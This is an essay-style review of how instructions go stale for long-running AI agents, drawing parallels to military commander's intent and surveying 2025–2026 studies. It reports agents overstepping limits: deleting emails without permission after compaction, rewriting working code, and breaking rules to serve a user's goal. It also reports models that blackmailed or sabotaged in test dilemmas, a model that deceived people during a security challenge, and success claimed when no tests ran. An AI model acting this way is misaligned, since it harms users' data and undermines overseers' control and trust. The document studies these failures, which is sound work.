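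Honig had hoped that evidence would persuade aid agencies to change. In a later piece for the Center for Global Development, he wrote that he still believed the diagnosis but that this theory of change had been "all wrong". People in the agencies, from field staff to senior managers, already knew about the problem. They were in much the same position as Milley, whose army had been preaching mission command for years.

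### Factories in a recession

The firms in the other study had a more common problem, a sudden loss of customers. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) examines whether manufacturers that had given local plant managers more power before the 2008–09 recession came through it better. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without permission and who really decided on hiring, new products and marketing. The researchers had sales figures for 1,330 of their firms, in ten countries, and for about 8,800 American plants from a separate census survey.

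In industries whose exports fell, sales dropped by 8.2 per cent a year in decentralised firms and 11.8 per cent in centralised ones. In other industries, the two groups did about equally well. The American plants showed a similar gap of 3.5 percentage points. The gap did not exist before the crisis and closed after roughly five years. By 2012 centralised American plants were recovering faster in the industries that had suffered most, so some of the advantage may have been temporary.

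It was not obvious in advance that decentralised firms would do better. In the researchers' model, the gain from central control is

*P*(1 − *α*)*k* − *C*.

Here *α* is the chance that the manager's favourite project is also the best one for the firm, and *k* is what the firm loses if it isn't. *P* is the chance that headquarters can tell from early results that the manager has chosen badly, and *C* is the cost of checking. Suppose *α* is one half, *k* is 10 and *C* is 2. In calm times, with *P* at 0.8, central control gains the firm 2. In turbulent times results vary for many reasons, and if *P* falls to 0.3, central control loses the firm 0.5. But a crisis may also set managers against headquarters, for instance over closing their own plants. If that doubles *k* to 20, central control gains the firm 1.

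Turbulence seems to have mattered more. Among the American plants, decentralisation helped most in industries where plants were adding and dropping products faster. Once Aghion and colleagues allowed for this product turnover, the apparent effect of falling exports shrank by about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. The main result also held when they compared plants within the same firm, which makes it less likely that decentralised firms were just better managed overall. They add that decentralisation is not the best choice in many environments.

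The parallel between firms and armies is closest on local knowledge. A plant manager who notices that customers want a different product is a little like a company commander who finds a bridge down. But the manager can telephone headquarters, and already has a fair idea of the purpose without a written statement of intent, since a factory is supposed to make money this year and next. An officer has much less to go on, because whether to hold or destroy a bridge can depend on a decision made elsewhere that morning.

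Despite these results, firms in trouble tend to centralise. Bakonyi and Murakozy (2019) surveyed more than 14,000 manufacturers in seven European countries and found that those whose sales fell furthest in 2009 were more likely to do so. Firms that centralised then grew more slowly after the crisis, even allowing for the size of the fall. Some of them may have had deeper problems that led them to centralise and also slowed their recovery. Still, a director looking at terrible sales figures is in a similar position to a general watching a drone feed, and seems just as ready to intervene.

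## How do instructions go stale when an AI agent works for hours or days?

Events can overtake an AI agent's instructions, just as they overtake a military order. The software that runs the agent may also delete an instruction partway through the job. A company commander who has lost contact with headquarters can still reread the written order, but an agent sometimes can't reread its instructions. An agent with an outdated instruction still has the user's request, so a statement of purpose may help it notice that the request no longer makes sense. If the instruction was deleted, the agent has no indication that anything is missing, and it may have lost the statement of purpose as well.

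### How a long-running agent works

Suppose an online shop gives an agent this invented brief on Tuesday evening:

> Move our customer records to the new database by Friday. Make a trial copy first, then empty the new database and copy everything again. Do not touch the orders table, because the accountants need it for an audit until Thursday.

Software called a scaffold sends the brief to an AI model, along with a list of tools for tasks such as opening files and running commands. The model replies with a request to use a tool. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to a record of the job, and sends the whole record back to the model. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. The model keeps no memory between calls, so an instruction that drops out of the record cannot affect its next decision.

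The record cannot grow forever, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The four models tested in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) have windows of between 400,000 and about a million tokens, which are words or parts of words. When the record gets close to the limit, most scaffolds use compaction, which means they ask the model to summarise the work so far and then replace the record with the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model. The agent can still reread any files it has saved.

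A lead agent can also hand part of the job to a sub-agent. The sub-agent has its own context window and starts with whatever the lead agent tells it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task the agent is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, most of them in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

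The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's main series in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time barely changed. But people differ a lot in how long they take over a task, and a systematic error as large as that difference would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the new figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. These hours also measure how long a person would take, and an agent may need more or less time. Salle and colleagues gave their agents six to ten hours per task, long enough for the shop's agent to work through the night with nobody watching.

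### When the world changes during the job

On Tuesday evening, an agent is told to make a trial copy of some data in a new database and then empty that database. It finishes the copy at midnight. At one o'clock, a colleague in another country sees that the new database is working and starts storing gift-card balances in it. At two, the agent empties the database as instructed and deletes the balances. The instruction was sound when it was given, but it became destructive once the colleague started using the database.

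There is little evidence on how agents cope with this because, as Salle and colleagues point out, most benchmarks for long tasks fix the objective at the start and don't involve the user after that. The nearest test, in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), used a simulated stock market that Arike and colleagues built in 2025 to study goal drift, an agent's tendency to stray from its original objective. Agents had to invest in low-emission companies until they passed a set threshold, and then maximise profit. The newer models, from 2025, consistently recognised when the goal had changed, but two of them, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still failed to pursue the new goal properly. This was an easy case because the brief specified the change in advance, whereas the shop's agent would have to discover the gift cards for itself.

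### Instruction files that nobody updates

Programmers keep standing instructions for agents in files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which agents read at the start of every session. These files mostly go stale between jobs. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives an example from Supabase, a database company. For 13 days after Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React toolkit, a file for agents still listed version 18 and included advice to avoid the newer version's features.

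Treude and Baltes ran an automatic checker over the instruction files of 356 public projects and flagged possibly outdated references to code in 23 per cent of them. A checker like this can raise false alarms, and it misses outdated advice that doesn't name any code.

Survey results differ on how often people edit the files. Xu and Wu cite one survey in which 73.8 per cent of the files in company projects had never changed, while *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites another in which users had edited four in five sets of instructions. An edited file can still be out of date, since people tend to add lines and leave the old ones alone. The second survey also found that 74 per cent of directives gave no reason, which makes it harder for an agent to tell whether a directive still applies.

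Xu and Wu tested what agents do when an instruction file conflicts with existing code. They built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, then had two current agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

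Xu and Wu blame the way agents receive the two sources. The scaffold presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instructions telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent, and the rewriting stopped.

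Following the file was sometimes reasonable, though. A project would look exactly the same if its team had just adopted a new convention and had not yet updated the old code. In that case, the added sentence would make agents ignore the new policy. Rewriting code until its tests fail is harder to excuse in either case.

Other stale lines are easy to notice when an agent follows them. In July 2026 the developers of pyflow, a program that analyses code, moved a folder of tests but left the old location in AGENTS.md. An agent that runs the listed command finds no tests. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied this line and two others from real projects. Across 732 runs, they gave agents 22 bugs to fix, with each line left stale, corrected or removed.

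Agents used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs, but they never went to an outdated code location that their tasks didn't require. They fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three versions. The researchers detected extra work only with the test command, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run. More worryingly, in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with that command, its first check of the repair ran no tests, although the scaffold reported success.

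None of the agents corrected the file. Disciplined initiative includes reporting a departure from orders, but these agents mostly worked around the stale line and left it for the next session.

### When a correction conflicts with the brief

At eleven on Wednesday morning, the shop's owner tells the agent to move the orders table too, because the audit has finished early. The agent now has two contradictory instructions and should follow the newer one.

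Older models were bad at taking in information that arrived late. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models tasks piece by piece over several turns of conversation. Average performance was 39 per cent lower than when they received the whole task at once, largely because the models guessed a complete answer too early and then relied on it. Better models have since replaced the ones in that study.

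Menon and colleagues tested whether agents would follow a reversal of their goal. After an agent had spent 15 steps trading for profit, they rewrote its system prompt, which holds its standing orders, to make low emissions the goal instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although a version of Sonnet that reasons before answering did much better. The test was harsher than most real corrections because nobody announced the change, and the new goal appeared at the top of a record full of the agent's own work towards the old one.

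In another test, the system prompt set profit as the goal, and a user message right after it set low emissions as the goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and standard Sonnet usually followed the message. Menon and colleagues count following the message as the failure, because models are supposed to rank the system prompt above the user. But the shop's owner would want the model to follow the message. If the original brief is in the system prompt and the correction comes as a user message, a model that ranks its instructions strictly may keep following the stale brief.

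### Instructions that lose their influence

By Wednesday evening, the shop's brief at the top of the record still contains its one-sentence ban on touching the orders table, but thousands of lines of file listings and error messages now follow it. *Slipstream* (2026) describes how models become less accurate as the record grows, even when it still contains everything they need. Prohibitions may be especially vulnerable. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites work by Gamage in which they weakened as a conversation went on, even though nothing was deleted.

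Arike and colleagues had found goal drift in several models, and traced it mainly to a habit of continuing whatever pattern the record contained. Menon and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, measuring drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*) / *T*,

where *A* is the money in shares that serve the goal, *M* is the money in shares that work against it, and *T* is the total budget. An agent with 80 of its 100 dollars in the right shares scores 0.2. One that has completely abandoned its goal scores 1.

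Every newer model stayed on or very close to its goal over 30 steps, despite news and stakeholder messages pushing against it. Only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over a job in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and several adopted its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. An agent that takes over another's unfinished work may therefore be influenced more by the record of that work than by its own instructions.

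Some apparent drift may come from a badly written brief. GPT-5-mini strayed from its goal when the prompt was unclear about whether the goal applied to shares the agent already held, and it stopped straying once the prompt made this clear.

### What compaction deletes

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described telling an agent to confirm before acting and then watching it delete her emails. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when the user said something like "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of those sessions.

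The summary kept the restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8 per cent), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37 per cent). Repeating the restriction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One summary suggests why some deletions remained, because it had dropped the restriction and also changed the job from suggesting deletions to making them. A clear statement of purpose at the start would not have helped that agent, since the summary had changed the purpose.

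In a larger test, the researchers planted restrictions in long records and found that on average only 17 per cent survived compaction. That figure probably exaggerates the problem for the best current agents, because most of the summarising models were small or openly available. Some of the records also joined more than a hundred separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably drop a request from the first as out of date by the last.

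Salle and colleagues used stronger models and more realistic jobs. In one, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary and 1.93 after the tenth, even though the scaffold asked the model to preserve the user's constraints. If every rule had the same chance of surviving each summary, about 3 per cent would have lasted to the tenth, but 36 per cent did. Differences between models help explain the gap, because Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of half a rule per summary while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped nearly all three.

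Losing a rule did not clearly cause the agents to break it, since when they cheated, they had started before the first compaction. The researchers suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to include it in the summary.

The same study looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but those files usually don't show that the user wanted it to stay out of a certain folder.

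This pattern is a problem for anyone who relies on anti-goals. A summary can also keep a limit but lose the reason for it. If compaction leaves "do not touch the orders table" in the shop's summary but drops the audit, the agent can't know that the ban ends on Thursday.

### What a sub-agent never hears

On Wednesday morning, before the owner's correction arrives, the lead agent asks a sub-agent to check the copied records: "Compare the two databases and fix any differences." This is a fair summary of the job, but it leaves out the ban, so the sub-agent never hears of it. The orders table counts as a difference because it exists only in the old database, and the sub-agent may well "fix" that by deleting the table. The Canadian platoon commander did much the same to his soldiers when he cut his orders to three lines.

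The sub-agent's brief can also go stale while the lead agent's is up to date. When the owner writes to the lead agent at eleven to say that the orders table should move too, the sub-agent will keep checking for a result the owner no longer wants unless the lead agent passes the message on.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that small misunderstandings can spread quickly down a chain of agents if each agent carries out any request that doesn't break a firm rule. They want agents to stop and question a request that is permissible but ambiguous. They base their case on studies of human organisations and don't measure how much a lead agent's paraphrase leaves out. Salle and colleagues suggest using sub-agents to avoid compaction, since each starts with an empty context window. They have not yet tested whether the user's limits reach sub-agents any more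 reliably than they survive a summary.

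## Does telling an AI agent the purpose help when its instructions fail?

Stating the purpose plausibly helps, but no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this directly. Papers on agents appear so fast that such an experiment could easily exist. Researchers have added reasons to agents' rules, removed their instruction files, organised their memories around purposes, and trained models on the reasons for good behaviour. In nearly all of these experiments the instructions stayed sound, so the results mostly show what a statement of purpose does when the instructions still work.

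### What would a direct test look like?

Researchers could give the online shop's agent one of three briefs:

- Steps only: "Make a trial copy of the customer records in the new database. Then empty the new database and copy everything again. Do not touch the orders table."
- Purpose only: "By Friday the shop must be able to run on the new database without losing any data. The accountants need the orders table exactly as it is until Thursday."
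- Both: the steps, followed by the purpose.

Partway through the job, the researchers would change something that made the instructed steps wrong. They would then judge the agent by whether it served the purpose, regardless of the steps it took. Testing each of the four kinds of staleness would require a different change.

| Kind of staleness | What the researchers change | What a good agent does |
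|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | An update removes the command for emptying the database | Gets a clean copy some other way |
| The task is already finished | A colleague copies all the records overnight | Checks the copy and leaves it alone |
| The task no longer serves its purpose | A colleague stores gift-card balances in the new database | Keeps the balances |
| The purpose has changed | The owner decides to keep the old database and says so in the shop's shared notes | Finds the note, stops and asks |

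Some runs should involve no change, because a stated purpose might lead an agent to abandon steps that still work. The researchers would also need several wordings of each brief, and a version of the steps padded to the length of the longest brief, in case length alone affects the agent. They could also test the steps with an added rule, such as "If a step no longer makes sense, stop and tell me." Xu and Wu used one sentence, which mentioned no purpose, to get agents to favour existing code over an outdated file, so a plain rule may work just as well.

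The runs without a change matter because most instructions don't go stale. Suppose that stating the purpose raises the success rate by *g* percentage points when the steps go stale and lowers it by *l* points when they don't. If the steps go stale in a share *q* of jobs, stating the purpose pays when *qg* is greater than (1 − *q*)*l*, which means

*q* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If stating the purpose gains 20 points when the steps are stale and loses 5 when they are not, it helps overall only if the steps go stale in more than a fifth of jobs. Existing experiments provide some evidence about the loss (*l*) but almost none about the gain (*g*).

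Military researchers thought about this problem before language models could do such work. In a 2017 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, Holder sorted the ways a robot might act on a soldier's intent into seven types. They range from obeying a basic command, through working out what "near the parked car" means, to working towards an end state without steady human input. Holder argued that a test of intent needs some ambiguity and flexibility, which begin with the fourth type, where the robot turns a general goal into specific tasks.

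The fifth type, adapting to a changed situation, comes closest to disciplined initiative. In one of Holder's examples, a robot on a rescue mission discovers that the hostages are not there and passes on information that could change or cancel the plan. Here the assigned task no longer serves its purpose. Another example, breaking off to help a casualty, involves a more urgent task that nobody assigned. The scale gives developers a goal, but Holder did not test any robots against it.

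A later Dutch project did build a tool, described in *How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025). It reads a commander's freely written intent, shows the commander a picture of what it has extracted, and turns the intent into a score for comparing plans. The picture works as a backbrief. Platoon commanders from the 11th Airmobile Brigade tried the tool and were pleasantly surprised by how much of the intent it had captured. But the tool helps with planning, before any order has gone stale. Shattuck and Woods's company commanders had also given satisfactory backbriefs, and most of them still went wrong when the plan failed.

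### Reasons in the brief

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested whether agents follow a rule more often when it comes with a reason. They added one rule to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks from ten projects. The rule required the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" under the first line of every Python function it added or changed.

The researchers wrote the rule in four ways. The first was a direct order, and the second added that the company's audit system used the marker to identify functions that agents had touched. The third began with "If you add or modify a Python function", and the fourth said never to add or modify one without the comment. Each model attempted every task three times with each version, and a session counted as compliant only if every function had its comment.

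| Model | Direct order | Order with a reason | "If…" | "Never… without…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Giving the reason made almost no difference to Opus's compliance. It cut Sonnet's by 22 points and tripled gpt-oss's, though only to a fifth of sessions. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one wording of each version, so Sonnet's drop may come from the particular sentence they used to give the reason, which was also longer than the direct order.

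If the results did generalise, the right brief would depend heavily on the model. Suppose that knowing the purpose raised every model's success rate by an invented 30 points on jobs whose steps went stale. Stating the purpose would then do more good than harm for Opus if at least about 3 per cent of jobs went stale, but for Sonnet only if at least about 43 per cent did. It would help gpt-oss even if none did. This is only a rough guide because it treats obedience to one rule as success at a whole job.

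The experiment doesn't test any of the four kinds of staleness, because the rule stayed sound. Knowing the reason also gave the agents nothing to decide, since only the comment would satisfy the audit system. A small change would make the experiment a direct test of the third kind. Halfway through the job, the agent could find a note saying that the audit system now ignores the comments and reads the project's change history instead. An agent that knew the reason for the comments could work out that they had become pointless, while one with only the direct order would have no way to connect the note to its instructions.

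The shop's owner might try to make an instruction expire by writing, "If the audit is still going on, do not touch the orders table." In all three combinations of model and software where the wording made a significant difference, agents followed the "if" version less often than the direct order or the order with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent has to judge first whether the condition applies, which makes the rule easier to overlook. However, the condition was true in every session they counted, so their results don't show whether agents would stop following the rule once it became false.

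### When the instruction really was stale

The experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues comes closer to the direct test. They left a line in an instruction file stale, corrected it or removed it. Besides the outdated test command and code location, they used an outdated procedure that pointed to a folder's old location. Agents went there in 55 of 80 runs with the stale line and in none with the corrected line. With the line removed, agents still looked in the wrong place in 20 of 80 runs, because they guessed from the structure of the code that the folder would be there.

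These are mostly cases of the first kind, in which the step cannot work as written. Agents with the stale procedure still fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs. They all had a bug report, which in effect stated the job's purpose, so the result fits the idea that an agent that knows its purpose can get past a broken step. But the experiment had no group that received the steps without the bug report. A missing folder is also easy to notice, whereas the gift-card balances would not produce an error message.

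The agents mentioned the instruction file before first taking a stale path in only 2 of 133 runs. If an agent follows a line in the file without weighing it, adding a reason may not change much. But the reason might also prompt the agent to stop and think. Mehtiyev and colleagues could test this by adding a fourth version of each line, stale but with its purpose attached.

Their choice of lines would make it hard for that test to show a benefit from stating the purpose, because a model hardly needs to be told why programmers run tests. Stating a purpose helps most when the agent could not have guessed it. Nothing in the shop's databases shows that accountants need the orders table until Thursday, so giving the reason for that ban helps the agent much more than giving the reason for a test command. Experiments on programming may therefore understate how much a stated purpose helps in jobs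 where the files don't contain the reasons.

### Whole instruction files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared four coding agents with and without an entire instruction file, on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised success rates by an average of 2.4 per cent, which could easily be chance. Files that the AI models wrote for themselves lowered success rates slightly, which could also be chance, and raised the cost of each task by more than 20 per cent.

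The agents did follow the instructions in the files. For example, they used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Descriptions of how a project was organised did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

This null result applies to instruction files as programmers write them, which mostly contain commands, conventions and descriptions of the code, usually without reasons. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test the effect of purposes separately from the files' other contents. Nothing changed while the agents worked, so the study isn't evidence about any of the four kinds of staleness.

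It also provides little evidence about vague briefs. Many of the original requests were too imprecise for anyone to test a solution, and some were blank, so the researchers had a model rewrite every request to include the expected behaviour and a precise specification. This made sense for their study, but it removed the gaps that a statement of purpose might have filled.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found a similar result with newer models. Claude Code solved 53.3 per cent of its tasks without an instruction file and 55.6 per cent with one, while Codex solved 58.8 per cent without and 56.9 per cent with. The study used only 17 tasks, and Khatri calculates that it would have missed even a 30-point improvement more than 40 per cent of the time. Roughly 120 to 200 tasks would be needed to detect a 10-point improvement reliably, and a direct test of purpose would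 probably need at least as many.

Khatri examined the failures and found that the agents that nearly succeeded mostly lacked skill, which no fact in the instruction file would have fixed. In one task, the agent had to make a program renew its login token before the token expired, but it made the program retry after a failure instead. Khatri attributes this to a poor design choice. A sentence of purpose, such as "Users should never see a login error", might have pointed the agent towards the better design, but nobody tested this.

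One of Khatri's projects suggests that a fact alone can guide an agent. Its instruction file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and finished about a quarter sooner. Only five tasks came from that project, and Khatri found the pattern after the main analysis, so it may be a fluke. Still, a warning like this has an advantage over an order never to run all the tests, because an agent could see that the warning was out of date if the tests became fast.

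### Purpose without steps

The brief that states only a purpose is closest to what the shop's owner would write in a hurry, but there is little good evidence about it. It cannot contain a stale step, but the agent has to choose every step itself and may settle on a bad guess early, as the older models did in Laban and colleagues' experiments. The agent can also make a plan on Tuesday evening and still be following it on Wednesday when it no longer works. Leaving out the steps therefore means that the agent's own plan can go stale instead of the owner's instructions, though the agent is at least there to revise it.

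*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' complaints about jobs they had handed to agents. In 13 per cent of the complaints, the agent had broken an explicit instruction; in 0.5 per cent, it had failed to adapt to changed circumstances. Taken at face value, this suggests that people should worry more about whether agents follow instructions than about whether the instructions have gone stale.

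The true ratio is probably less lopsided. A user who said "do not delete anything" will notice a deletion, but one who left an old line in an instruction file may never learn that an agent wasted an hour following it. The jobs people hand over also get longer every few months, which gives circumstances more time to change. The complaints are still a reason to care about *l*, the harm a stated purpose does when the steps are still sound. Some of that harm may come from overreach, since agents in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) that broke a rule most often justified it by the user's goal.

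### Purpose in the agent's memory

Even a well-written statement of purpose can't help an agent if compaction deletes it. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Hippocam that keeps a separate record of its purposes and uses it to decide what else to remember.

The record is a stack, with the broadest purpose at the bottom and the most immediate at the top. Each entry has a label, a reason for pursuing that purpose now, and the conditions for ending it in success or failure. Before each agent turn, a second component reads the conversation and decides whether to add or close an entry. When an entry closes, a third component replaces the detailed messages about that work with a summary of whatever may be useful for the remaining purposes. The agent can still look up the original messages in an archive.

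For the shop's agent, part of the stack might look like this:

- Move the customer records to the new database by Friday, because the shop will run on it from then on. This ends when the shop can run on the new database, or if the owner cancels the move.
- Empty the new database, because it holds only trial data. This ends when the database is empty, or if it turns out to hold anything else.

The second entry would protect the gift cards if the agent checked before deleting. Its reason includes the assumption that the colleague's work has made false, and its failure condition specifies when the agent should stop. The ford at Mill Bridge is a similar case, because the company knew why the battalion had rejected it.

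Zeng and colleagues' instructions for managing the stack come close to the military idea of intent. A setback doesn't close an entry, since "the attempt failed, the purpose stands", and any recovery goes on the stack beneath the same purpose. In principle, this handles a task that turns out to be impossible. The success conditions should catch a task that someone has finished early, and the failure conditions should catch some cases in which a task no longer serves its purpose. A change of purpose is harder to catch, because the component that manages the stack receives only the conversation. The stack won't change if the owner cancels the move in a meeting.

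The experiments tested memory, though, and none of them changed an agent's orders partway through. In the most relevant one, the researchers kept the stack but stopped telling the summarising component the agent's purposes. The benchmark tested an agent's memory over a long conversation, with tasks either given one at a time or mixed together. Without the purposes, the score fell from 85.1 to 77.8 per cent on separate tasks and from 88.7 to 65.6 per cent on mixed ones. The share of filler that survived in the summaries rose from 14 to 63 per cent.

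In a separate example, the agent read a restaurant menu and later had to order from it. When the summariser could see the agent's purposes, it kept the individual dishes, and the agent ordered one of them. When it couldn't, it kept mainly the categories and number ranges, and the agent ordered a dish that wasn't on the menu.

The drop on mixed tasks looks large, but each figure comes from a single run, and a statistical test put the probability of a difference at least that lopsided arising by chance at 0.11. Zeng and colleagues also found that some of the gap came from how the agent phrased its answers or how the benchmark graded them. The result is modest evidence that a known purpose helps a summariser choose what to keep. Keeping the right things would make an agent less likely to lose its instructions, which matters for every kind of staleness, but the result doesn't show that the agent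 would recognise a stale instruction it had kept.

Another of their tests addresses that question more directly. The agent read a long series of facts, some of which replaced earlier ones, and then answered questions that depended on the latest version. It got 97 per cent right when the series was about 6,000 tokens long and 41 per cent right at 64,000. In some of the failures, the agent had kept the newer evidence but still chose the obsolete fact. This situation resembles one in which a change of purpose reaches the agent as one message among thousands. The researchers did not repeat the test without the purposes, so the results don't show whether the stack contributed to the correct answers. Access to the archive clearly helped, since accuracy on the longest series fell to 27 per cent without it.

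An agent also has to check whether its instructions are still current. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited memories containing a constraint that a later decision had replaced. The agents rarely consulted the original record when they could use only two of their six actions for checking, but they consulted it in 88.7 per cent of cases when they could use four. Commander's intent has the same weakness, since a company that knows what to look for may have no soldiers to spare for a patrol.

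### Reasons in training

A developer can also try to build purposes into the model before any user writes a brief. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. In fictional dilemmas, the model misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average, blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime to achieve a goal.

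The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario, using temporary instructions that made the AI more likely to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3 per cent. The AI did the right thing in both sets, but in the second it also tended to explain why.

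In a third set of examples, the AI faced no temptations and instead gave thoughtful advice to users who described their own ethical dilemmas. Training on this set matched the best results from the examples of temptation with about a tenth as much text as the first set, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The rate was 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values. The quality of the explanation seems to have mattered a lot, although the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways.

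This is the best evidence that reasons carry over to new situations better than examples of correct behaviour. Shattuck and Woods had much the same hope when they wanted commanders to explain how they reached their decisions. But the study is only loosely relevant to stale instructions, because the goals in its dilemmas were still current and the model's mistake was to pursue them by terrible means. The training therefore taught something more like implicit intent, the limits that nobody bothers to write down. An agent that improvises when its steps fail will need those limits, but it can't learn from them whether the shop still wants to move its database, because no developer could have known that in advance.

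How well such lessons generalise depends on the training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases close to the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on their separate assessments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Training on examples of giving advice generalised better, but a model that has learned to weigh reasons when a user asks about a copyright dispute may still empty the database when it is working as an agent overnight.

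## What can go wrong when an agent acts on purpose rather than instructions?

An agent that knows the purpose of a job can work around a broken step, but it can also work around a limit the user meant to keep. Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent that the shop must be able to run on the new database by Friday, and that the accountants need the orders table left unchanged until Thursday for an audit. On Wednesday night the agent discovers that the new database rejects any customer record whose orders are missing. It reasons that the owner cares most about the Friday deadline, and moves the orders table during the audit. An agent with only a list of steps might have done the same, but it would have had less reason to think the move was justified.

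The agent might also respect every limit but misread the purpose. Say the owner asked it to finish the move "without losing any data". The shop has erased several customers' records at their request. The agent finds those records in an old backup, mistakes them for data lost in the move, and restores them. Nothing in the brief forbade this, and a rule to ask when in doubt would not have helped, because the agent was sure it understood what the owner wanted.

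Overreach is hard to tell from good judgement because the reasoning looks much the same. If the accountants finish early and the agent finds their signed report in a shared folder, the ban on the orders table is stale, and an officer exercising disciplined initiative would have a decent case for ignoring it. An agent that hasn't found such a report can also conclude that the ban no longer serves the owner, but it lacks good evidence. An agent with a deadline may not weigh the evidence very carefully.

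### When the goal and a limit conflict

Jiang and Tang put agents under realistic pressure to finish their tasks, with no attacker trying to mislead them. According to a research note by Failure-First, GPT-4o's score for keeping to its safety constraints fell 23 per cent, from 0.711 to 0.545, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell 22 per cent. Better models have since replaced both, so the experiment is better evidence of the kind of mistake agents make than of how often they make it now.

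In another set of tests, researchers asked an unreleased model to solve a hard security challenge. A commentator quoted by SecurityBrief UK says the model's deception was a by-product of pursuing that goal, and warns that a capable agent will try methods nobody approved, including social pressure on real people. The attack failed because a person noticed the bad code and refused it. The researchers had switched off the safety filters, so a released model would presumably behave better.

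Sometimes the brief misleads the agent. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) mentions three Anthropic evaluations that caused real-world incidents because a misconfiguration gave the models internet access that their prompts said they lacked. The prompts were wrong from the start, so they were not strictly stale. But an agent that believes it is in a sealed environment has less reason to worry about side effects, however well it understands its purpose.

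None of these cases shows that stating the purpose makes overreach more common. Every agent had a goal of some sort, and nobody compared these agents with ones that had only steps. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* that cited the user's goal when they broke a rule might have broken it anyway and given another reason.

### Two tie-breaks

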